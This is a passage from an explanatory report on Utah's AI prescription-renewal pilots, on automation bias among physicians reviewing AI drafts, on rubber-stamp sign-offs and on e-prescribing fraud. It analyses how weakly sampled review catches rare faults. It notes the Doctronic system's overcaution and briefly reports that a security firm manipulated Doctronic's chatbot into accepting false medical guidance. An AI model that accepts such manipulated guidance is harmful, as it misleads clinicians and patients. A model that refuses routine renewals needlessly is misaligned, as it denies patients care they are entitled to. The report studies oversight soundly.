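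On the same day, Doctronic could send a pharmacist a renewal for amlodipine that no physician had yet reviewed and one for finasteride, a prostate drug, that a physician had approved. If both were accurately labeled as AI-generated, the pharmacist still couldn't tell from the label which one a physician had seen.

Even if physicians found nothing wrong in the first phase, the system could still have rare faults. If 1.2% of its renewals were faulty, physicians reviewing 250 of them would still find no faults about one time in 20. With 1,250 reviews, a fault rate of 0.24% would give the same chance of finding none.

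### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from the first phase. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The AI system recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations, or 65 to 66, and wanted more information about the other six or seven. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* gives a confirmatory laboratory result as an example of such information.

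A second physician then reviewed the disputed requests and agreed with the system on about four of them. The state also reported that at least one of the two physicians agreed with the system in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure could not have been lower than 91%, because the second physician saw only requests that the first had questioned. Nobody reviewed the 65 approvals again, though a second review might have produced new objections. The 97% therefore shows how often Doctronic could find at least one physician out of two who accepted the renewal. Smith would presumably want to know how often a physician reviewing a request like hers would have held it back, and the 91% is a better guide to that.

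Second physicians approved roughly two-thirds of the disputed requests. If the first physicians had objected at random, second physicians with the same habits would have approved about 91%. The lower share suggests that some requests had gaps that both physicians noticed.

A renewal may have been harmless even if the physician wanted a laboratory result first. At about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, the third phase removes the physician from most renewals. At the rate seen in the first five months, about one renewal in 11 would then go out even though a reviewing physician would have asked for more information first.

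The system did not recommend renewal for the other 28 requests, and physicians judged about nine of those decisions (31%) overly cautious. In the state's results sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), officials called overcaution welcome in a new system and wrote that they were not rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning turned all nine into renewals, the system would recommend renewal for 81 requests in 100 instead of 72, and the 91% figure would describe an earlier version of the system.

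The reviewers worked for a company that wants the pilot to advance. Both main results suit Doctronic because they suggest that its system is usually right and, when it's wrong, often too cautious. The reviewers may still be right. They favored renewal for 91% of the requests the system recommended for renewal but only 31% of those it escalated, so they weren't approving everything. But if they saw the system's recommendation before deciding, they could have been following it.

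The reviewers also judged each renewal by the information the AI system had gathered. If Smith forgot to mention her dizziness, or the system failed to ask about it, the reviewer would not know about it either and might well agree with the system. Independent reviewers would have the same problem unless they also had her chart or could talk to her.

Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. If it had covered 250 requests, and so 180 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, allowing only for chance.

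The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of undated slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI system as often as they agreed with each other, but gives no figures. A fair comparison would need two physicians to review the same requests separately, including the undisputed ones, and the published procedure for second reviews did not work that way. The state has also started an independent evaluation.

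### What a 5% sample can catch

In the third phase, a physician will usually discover a faulty renewal only if it is in the monthly sample. If physicians review a random share *s* of renewals and *k* renewals are faulty, each faulty one has a probability of 1 − *s* of going unreviewed. The probability that all of them go unreviewed is (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

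If physicians sampled 5% of renewals, Doctronic would have to issue 14 faulty ones before the physicians had an even chance of catching one. If they sampled 10%, it would take seven. These numbers assume that physicians recognize every fault they see, and would roughly double if they recognized only half.

| Share sampled | Faults that reviewers recognize | Faulty renewals for an even chance of catching one | For a 95% chance |
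|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 14 | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 28 | 119 |
| 10% | All | 7 | 29 |
| 10% | Half | 14 | 59 |

Reviewers would probably catch fewer than half of some kinds of fault. A reviewer who has only the AI system's interview and the dispensing history may have no way of knowing that Jones stopped Smith's drug. Reviewing a larger sample of renewals would do little to help.

Sampling works much better for common problems than for rare ones. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 50. If physicians objected to 9% of those, the company would see four or five objections a month. A fault that affected one renewal in 1,000 would occur about once a month, and the company would have to sample for 14 months to have an even chance of catching it.

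Doctronic has other ways to find faults. The agreement calls for "structured" sampling, which could find more faults than a random sample by concentrating on riskier drugs. The company also plans to have a language model check every patient interaction. From the second phase on, Doctronic must report how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a physician. A low rate would be reassuring only if the pharmacists could tell which renewals came from the AI system.

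### The medical board's objection

The state's medical board, which advises the Division, learned about the program only after it had gone live. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately. The signers argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without this, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

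The Division and the Office refused the next day. They replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase, so the program was already operating safely at the standard of care. They also complained in a footnote that the board members had acted outside a public meeting.

The reply was fair for April 2026, when physicians reviewed every renewal, but the board was objecting to a program designed to move beyond that phase. Reviewing every renewal makes the first phase safer, but we learn rather little from it about how safe it is to stop. The board described how renewals ought to work. Many ordinary renewals probably don't involve the full reassessment it had in mind, since the Mayo Clinic doctors approved most requests even when the monitoring was out of date.

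The Office and the board later formed a joint working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The Office had proposed further changes in its May memorandum. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures, and would send the case to a physician if any answer was yes. It would also stop renewing short, tapering courses of steroids on its own. The only contract changes listed in the FAQ are the new rule for drug groups and the removal of flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. Whether the other proposals became binding is unclear.

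### Legion Health and the October 2026 pilots

Utah's second agreement covers a narrower group of patients. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, uses AI to renew non-controlled drugs for stable patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety. Signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy trigger an immediate review by a clinician, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*.

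Legion must also reach numerical targets. The Doctronic agreement has none, which is strange because its pilot covers nearly 200 drugs and Legion's is narrower. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's AI system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000 requests, the target is more than 99%, or at most nine disagreements. Doctronic's early results would miss the first target even on the 97% measure, though the two companies may calculate agreement differently.

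In October 2026 the state added three more pilots. They cover prescription renewals, first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI runs the new renewal pilot, Nolla Health treats acne and Expect Fitness provides the therapy plans. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

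Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state also brought in outside evaluators. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health.

Nolla runs the first of Utah's AI pilots to issue initial prescriptions, at prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A pharmacist who receives a Doctronic renewal can assume that a clinician once chose the drug, but a first prescription from Nolla gives the pharmacist no earlier decision to rely on. The system may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must turn away or escalate minors, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne.

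The state also requires that two independent physicians both approve such a prescription before it goes out. Under Doctronic's 97% measure, by contrast, one approval out of two counted as agreement.

| Pilot | Physician review before sending | Review afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
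| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Every prescription, by two physicians, for hundreds of cases | Weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed safety stops |

### Where Doctronic stood in December 2026

Doctronic's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. Under the agreement, the company could request one extension of up to 12 months, and the Office had to decide before the term ended. In late October, the FAQ still said that the Office would decide on any continuation and could grant up to two extensions. Utah does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, so it is unclear whether Doctronic may still renew prescriptions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) included Doctronic in an overview of the pilots on October 9, but the company's original term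 had not yet expired.

It is also unclear whether Doctronic ever left the first phase. It was still there seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should regularly publish their pilot's current phase and the dates of any phase changes. A pharmacist could check such a report to see whether physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal before it went out. The promised label would identify the renewal as AI-generated in every phase.

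## Does a professional's sign-off show that a professional reviewed the request?

A sign-off shows that somebody approved a request through the professional's account. It is much weaker evidence that the professional read the request, let alone checked it. In one simulation, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty messages an AI system drafted for them, although reviewers in some other studies removed most of the errors. Professionals have also signed insurance denials, medical equipment orders and a court ruling with little sign of having checked them.

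### Physicians reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) put 20 primary care physicians in a position much like Mark Jones's when an AI agent drafts his answer to a renewal request. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending." According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misnamed a drug, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

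PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the errors in four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft without any edits. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

These numbers imply that, for each faulty draft, at least four physicians edited the text but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of review would have accepted those replies.

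All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation can't show how many of these errors they would have made on their own. Other experiments did include a comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The gap was presumably larger on the three cases with errors, since the averages cover all six.

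Wrong advice can also lead professionals to make worse decisions than they would make with no advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians how they would treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. For the conditions that an AI model tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Clinicians who saw the model's wrong predictions were right 50% of the time, although they had read the case before the predictions appeared.

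Experience only partly protects professionals from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which made the supposed product look reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

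### Why reviewers follow a wrong draft

Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads reviewers to make errors of commission, in which they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook problems the system didn't flag. For example, a reviewer might approve a doubled dose because the draft contains it. If an agent's draft doesn't mention that Mary Smith has been dizzy, Jones may not think to ask about it.

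The effort required to correct a mistake seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labeled suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favorable attitude toward AI. Similarly, Jones can approve Smith's renewal with a click, but to reject it properly he has to open her chart, find the problem and probably contact her.

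People also defer to an AI system more readily when they find its output hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. The paper cites a simulated study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. Following the system is therefore often sensible. A reviewer who deferred to a usually reliable agent would be right most of the time, and would have little reason to notice that the habit had made the review worthless.

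Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts they saw were fine. If so, Jones could become a worse reviewer as his clinic's agent improves. He might catch one faulty draft in three while the agent is new and makes more errors, but a smaller share after he has approved several hundred good drafts. The experiments used high error rates (4 of 18 drafts and 12 of 40 mammograms), so they may understate how often reviewers miss rare errors in everyday work.

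### What reduces automation bias

Making the AI system explain itself helps only sometimes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI system's output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An agent that wrote "patient stable, recent labs normal" would give Jones a reason to approve without helping him check. Putting the dated laboratory result next to the draft would be better, but even that may not be enough. Mayo Clinic doctors had red crosses for missing information right below each renewal request, and they still approved most of those requests.

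Asking people to decide before they see the AI system's recommendation works better, according to the same research. Jones would look at Smith's request and chart, record "renew" or "don't renew", and only then see the agent's draft. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had read the case first but hadn't committed to an answer, which may be why reading alone didn't protect them. The drawback is time, because if Jones has to make every decision before he sees the draft, the agent mainly saves him typing.

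Clinics could reserve this method for a sample of requests or for riskier drugs. They could also try to shape reviewers' expectations of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions accurate expectations and slow, deliberate thinking as possible remedies, and notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. By that logic, new reviewers should probably see some of the agent's mistakes early.

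Another approach is to hide the AI system's doubtful predictions. In one arm of their experiment, Jabbour and colleagues replaced wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw the message left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without an AI system. Those who saw it had confirmed beforehand that they understood it to mean only that the model was giving no prediction, though some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent.

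The experiment also tested the method under favorable conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one. A real system has to guess when it is wrong. If Jones's agent were wrongly confident about Smith, Jones would receive a draft that looked like all the others.

### When review catches errors

Clinicians use only some of the AI drafts they are given. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found in audit logs from a New York health system that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts for patient messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other live pilots also used few drafts, and edited nearly all of those before sending them.

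The AI drafts that clinicians use also seem to be better than the ones they discard. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,570 messages at Stanford Health Care. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used contained an average of 0.27 errors each, while the discarded drafts contained 0.69. Clinicians were especially good at avoiding drafts with conspicuous faults, such as a wrong patient name or an incomplete answer.

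Subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. This is what one would expect, but the evidence is thin. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and one or two drafts could account for the differences, which were about one percentage point or less. An AI checker labeled the errors, and its labels exactly matched a physician's for only half of the 100 messages tested.

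A discarded draft was not necessarily checked either. A clinician may prefer to write a short reply, and the New York system drafted answers even to messages that nobody answered. Discarding a draft renewal is also harder than discarding a draft message, because the request still needs an answer and the agent has already prepared the easiest one.

Better evidence comes from studies that followed particular errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the invented procedures, and the one who left them in was the least experienced. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI system, contained clinically significant hallucinations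 (invented findings or facts). Cardiologists overseeing the system identified most of the hallucinations, and the combination produced fewer errors overall.

The largest improvement was in notes produced with speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

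The value of a sign-off therefore varies widely. Suppose six of every 100 renewals that Jones's agent drafts are faulty. If Jones missed two-thirds of them, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation did, four would still reach the pharmacy. If he removed errors as effectively as the people who reviewed the speech-recognition notes, fewer than one would.

The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Cardiologists who tried an AI note-taker in Dutch describe some of its mistakes in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. The software turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and once advised a heart patient to "continue chemotherapy". A physician who reads such a note at all is likely to notice these errors, and one who wrote the note from memory of a consultation also knows that nobody applied a splint.

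Jones may have no such memory when he reviews a renewal, because he may not have seen Smith for months. The typical fault in a renewal is also an omission, such as a side effect nobody asked about or another clinic's decision to stop the drug. *For the record* points out that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reviewer has to recognize what isn't there.

The AI system's summary may also be wrong in a way that makes the recommendation look right to a reviewer who relies on it. In March 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that it had got Doctronic's public chatbot to accept false medical guidance, and Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* noted that such manipulation could influence medical summaries. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic replied that the Utah system was structurally different and could renew only existing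 prescriptions, and that physicians reviewed all prescriptions in its nationwide service.

The second part of that reply relies on sign-off, which would catch a false summary only if the physician compared the summary with the patient's chart.

*From authoring to editing*, a paper about AI-written clinical notes, argues that hospitals assume the reviewing physician will catch errors, but published studies don't show that physicians actually review the notes or are good at reviewing them. The studies mostly measure time saved and workload. The same doubt applies to the 91% agreement rate in Utah.

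### Cigna's medical directors

The best-documented example of large-scale sign-off comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. It involves payment denials and a fairly simple matching program, not an AI model. The program, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares each bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers a test or procedure acceptable. If the diagnosis on the bill isn't on the list, the program prepares a denial. A medical director, a physician employed by Cigna, then signs it.

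In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. By comparison, a primary care doctor spends one to three minutes on a refill request.

Cigna's denial letters carried a physician's name, and patients had to assume that the physician had considered their case. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one for a $350 vitamin D test. The medical director who signed it had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. He then appealed to an external reviewer,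 who read his medical record and found the test justified seven months after it was done, and Cigna eventually paid.

So the check that worked came from outside the company, used the patient's record, and happened only because the patient insisted. Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Patients who didn't appeal mostly paid or gave up, so the number of successful appeals doesn't measure how many denials were wrong.

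Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It described PxDx as a way to speed up approvals and send mismatched claims to medical directors, who, it said, reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

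Part of this defense is reasonable. If physicians wrote the coverage policy carefully and a bill plainly falls outside it, a second physician may have little to add, just as a cosigner at Penn Medicine may add little to a renewal that has passed the refill protocol. The former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But in that case the professional judgment is in the list, while the signature on the letter suggests a judgment about the patient. Van Terheyden's case shows that the two judgments can differ.

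Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They mainly argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that California law requires one by a licensed physician. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. The judge was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible legal claim, not whether Cigna's doctors had actually worked as the patients alleged. He dismissed the patients' direct claim for unpaid benefits but, as Courthouse News reported, gave them a chance to amend their complaint.

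The order bears on Doctronic's promise to label its renewals. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial came with a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Three patients had no such letters, so the judge found that PxDx had not handled their claims and dismissed their complaints about the review process. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, had a letter indicating PxDx review. According to the complaint, he learned that Cigna was using the system on patients' claims only from ProPublica's article, five years after Cigna says it denied his claim. Cigna's staff could tell from the letter that PxDx had been used, but Rentsch evidently did not learn this from it.

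The courts have not yet decided whether the directors' reviews were adequate. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed October 29 as the deadline for the patients to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027, so it may take more than four years of litigation to establish what a medical director did before signing. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

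### A judge signs an order with invented cases

US judges often sign orders that they asked one side's lawyer to draft, much as Jones might sign an agent's draft. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a woman asked the trial court to reopen the divorce because she had not been properly notified of it. Her former husband's lawyer drafted an order denying the request. The judge signed it, although two of the court decisions it relied on did not exist.

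The judge's signature turned a lawyer's draft into a ruling that bound both parties. The woman appealed and pointed out the invented cases. Her former husband's lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were bogus, by the appeals court's count. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that the lawyer had used generative AI but did not establish this.

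The error was easy to find, since anyone with a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, but neither the lawyer who submitted the draft nor the judge who signed it appears to have done so. The other side had a strong reason to look, and an appeals court could undo the result.

Smith's renewal has no opposing side. If Jones wrongly approves it, Smith gets the tablets she asked for, the pharmacy makes a sale, and nobody has an immediate reason to complain. Van Terheyden and the woman in Georgia both discovered a careless sign-off because it had left them worse off, but a careless approval is more likely to go unnoticed until it does harm.

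### DMERx and the doctors' orders

For years, an online platform called DMERx generated doctors' orders for orthotic braces, pain creams and other items, with the medical justification already written. Marketers found older people through advertisements and call centers, and telemedicine companies paid doctors to sign the orders. According to the US Justice Department, the doctors signed after a brief phone call with the patient or no contact at all, while the orders falsely stated that they had examined the patient.

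Equipment suppliers and pharmacies used the signed orders to bill Medicare and other insurers for more than $1 billion, and the insurers paid more than $360 million. In June 2025 a federal jury in Florida convicted Gary Cox, who ran the company behind the platform, of conspiracy and other crimes.

The Cox case shows how little a payer can learn from a doctor's signature. Real, licensed doctors signed the orders for real patients, many of whom had agreed to accept a brace. Prosecutors described how the conspirators removed what one of them called "dangerous words" from the orders because they might have prompted Medicare to audit the suppliers. Cox and his partners knew what they were doing, so we can't use the case to estimate how often honest doctors sign without reading.

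An insurer that compared each order with its written requirements would have found that the order met them, since the platform had produced the text for that purpose. But each order falsely stated that an examination had taken place. To discover that, somebody had to check outside the order, for example by asking the patient whether she had ever spoken to the doctor. The signature was supposed to make such checks unnecessary, but criminal investigators eventually did them, after the insurers had paid.

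### Police reports and the missing first draft

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from a camera's audio. The officer edits the draft, fills in marked gaps and signs the report. Prosecutors use the report to decide on charges, and defense lawyers use it to question the officer, sometimes many months later. Both treat it as the officer's own account.

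This review may be stronger than Jones's review of a renewal because the officer was at the scene. An officer who remembers the incident can correct errors in the software's draft that someone reading only the transcript could not. But a fluent draft can also change what the officer remembers, and a later reader needs to know which parts came from the officer.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its original drafts. An Axon product manager had publicly said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police departments and prosecutors. If a report contained a false statement, the officer could blame the software, and nobody could check that claim by comparing the signed version with the draft. The group identified this flaw in the process but did not identify a particular false report.

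California passed Senate Bill 524 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. If a police officer uses AI to write any part of a report, the report must disclose this and name the program. The officer must also sign a statement that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program drew on.

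The officer's statement adds legal responsibility, but a hurried officer can sign it as easily as the report itself. The stored draft is more useful because a defense lawyer can compare it with the final report and the recording. If the draft says that a suspect reached for his waistband and nothing in the recording supports it, the lawyer can see that the software wrote the sentence and ask the officer why he left it in.

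A clinic could do the same with renewals by keeping each of the agent's drafts next to the version Jones approved. However, *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that few edits may mean either an accurate draft or too little scrutiny. An edit isn't always an improvement either. The paper cites a study of hospital quality data in which human error caused nearly half of the disagreements between AI systems and human reviewers.

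If Jones approved 500 drafts in a row without changing anything, the stored drafts and his signatures alone couldn't show whether he had read them. To learn how often he catches faults, the clinic could occasionally place a deliberately faulty draft in his queue, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and stop it before it reached the pharmacy.

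## How are fraudulent prescriptions detected, and which ones get through?

In the Cigna and DMERx cases, the signatures came from the doctors themselves, but the doctor named on a forged prescription may not know about it. DEA's *Diversion News* (2024) warned that US pharmacies had filled tens of thousands of fake electronic prescriptions for controlled substances, the drugs with the strictest rules on who may sign. In the two largest cases described below, impostors obtained working prescribing accounts, and their prescriptions looked much like any others when they reached pharmacies. One of these schemes was discovered because a pharmacist thought a prescription was odd.

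### Signing for a controlled substance

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) requires doctors to have a credential before they electronically prescribe controlled substances, such as the opioid oxycodone. A federally approved company must check the doctor's identity and issue the credential through two channels, such as email and post, so access to the doctor's email alone isn't enough to obtain it. A hospital may instead check its own doctors by comparing each one with a government photo ID and confirming the state license and DEA registration. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023) calls identity proofing "critical" to the security of the system.

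Two people must then give Jones permission to sign prescriptions in the software. In a hospital, both must work outside the office that checked his identity (Federal Register, 2024). This makes it hard for one dishonest employee to create a fake prescriber.

When Jones signs, the software displays the patient's name, the drug, the quantity and the directions. He marks the prescription as ready, then authenticates with two of three factors: something he knows, such as a password, a physical trait, such as a fingerprint, or a separate device he carries. He sees a notice that he is "legally signing the prescription(s)", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*. The software adds a digital signature, which makes later changes detectable. Nobody else may sign a prescription that lists Jones as the prescriber, and he must not let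 anyone else use his password or device.

Under these rules, a pharmacist has much better evidence that Jones was personally involved than with an ordinary renewal of Mary Smith's Calan SR, which a nurse may be able to send from her own login. That evidence doesn't show that he read the prescription carefully. Staff may prepare it for him, and he can sign several prescriptions for the same patient with one authentication once he has marked each one as ready.

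The identity-proofing standard in the rules is also out of date. DEA acknowledged in 2020 that NIST had published a newer one, according to Biometric Update, but the rules still cited the old standard in August 2026. DEA also asked in 2020 whether doctors were using text-message codes as one of their two authentication factors. These codes are weak evidence of a doctor's identity if someone else controls the phone number.

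### Benjamin Washington's false accounts

From September 2020 to May 2023, Benjamin Washington and his accomplices stole the personal details of dozens of doctors, including their NPIs and DEA numbers. They used these details, false identification and hijacked phone numbers to open e-prescribing accounts in the doctors' names. According to *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California), they sent at least 5,600 fraudulent prescriptions for controlled substances, collected drugs from pharmacies across the country and sold them. In January 2026 a federal judge sentenced Washington to 65 months in prison.

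Identity proofing was the control that failed. Somebody accepted the impostors as the doctors they claimed to be, and the later controls then helped the impostors. Two-factor authentication can establish that the signer is the person who received the credential, but here that person was presumably an impostor. A digital signature would have protected the fraudulent prescription from tampering on its way to the pharmacy.

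The Kansas pharmacy board had identified the same weakness. According to Braman (2024) of the Kansas hospital association, the board said identity proofing was not secure enough to prevent fraud because e-prescribing vendors were not highly regulated. The federal rules are detailed, but each vendor or credential company has to apply them to applicants it may never meet, and an impostor who fails with one company can try another.

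The prosecutors don't explain in their statement what exposed the scheme. Its slow pace may have helped it last. The group sent an average of fewer than six prescriptions a day, spread over dozens of doctors' names, and at least one member asked a pharmacy technician about doctors' prescribing habits to avoid detection.

The real doctors were badly placed to notice the fraud. The rules require a doctor who discovers a prescription he did not sign to tell DEA within one business day. But if an impostor opened an account in Jones's name, Jones could not log in to it, and pharmacies' renewal requests and dispensing notices would presumably go there instead of to his clinic.

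### How a pharmacist exposed Devin Magarian

Devin Magarian's group worked much faster, using automated software to write prescriptions for fictitious patients. Prosecutors said it sent 18,500 fraudulent prescriptions to 18 states within five hours, according to Insurance Journal. That is about one a second. Magarian pleaded guilty in federal court in November 2026 (Mullarkey, 2026, *Florida man pleads guilty in prescription oxycodone scheme that victimized Nassau doctors*).

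Early reports described the group as creating fraudulent accounts, as in the Washington case. By the time of the guilty plea, prosecutors described the group as taking over physicians' accounts. Many of these physicians had noticed a surge of text messages in the days before they lost control of their phones and accounts.

In February 2023, a Long Island pharmacist alerted the authorities to a suspicious prescription from an out-of-state doctor. That month, police arrested a man outside a Great Neck pharmacy after he collected two prescriptions that were not in his name. According to DEA's *FL Man Who Allegedly Commandeered E-Prescribing Privileges of Doctors Charged* (2024), investigators found that he had been in contact with Magarian.

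Local investigators had first suspected a "dirty doctor", Newsday reported. Then they learned that the doctor had already told the DEA about unusual activity on his phone and prescribing license. So the doctor and the pharmacist had each noticed part of the fraud, but the doctor's report had not reached the investigators. Police arrested Magarian in January 2024, eleven months after the pharmacist's alert.

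It is hard to tell how many of the group's prescriptions got through. The district attorney said in 2024 that the group had issued and filled tens of thousands of them. Federal prosecutors later spoke only of "thousands of pills" and put the group's earnings at $75,000 to $250,000 a month.

The price of the drugs suggests the lower figure is closer. When police arrested Magarian, he had come to collect about $14,000 for seven oxycodone prescriptions of 90 tablets each, or $2,000 per prescription. At that price, only 125 prescriptions would bring in even $250,000 in a month. The group also sold prescriptions that customers had to fill themselves, presumably for less, so the real number could be several times higher, but it would still be a small part of the 18,500 that the group sent in five hours. Most of those may have failed, but the published accounts don't show whether pharmacists refused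 them or nobody came to collect the drugs.

### The pharmacist's duty and the warning signs

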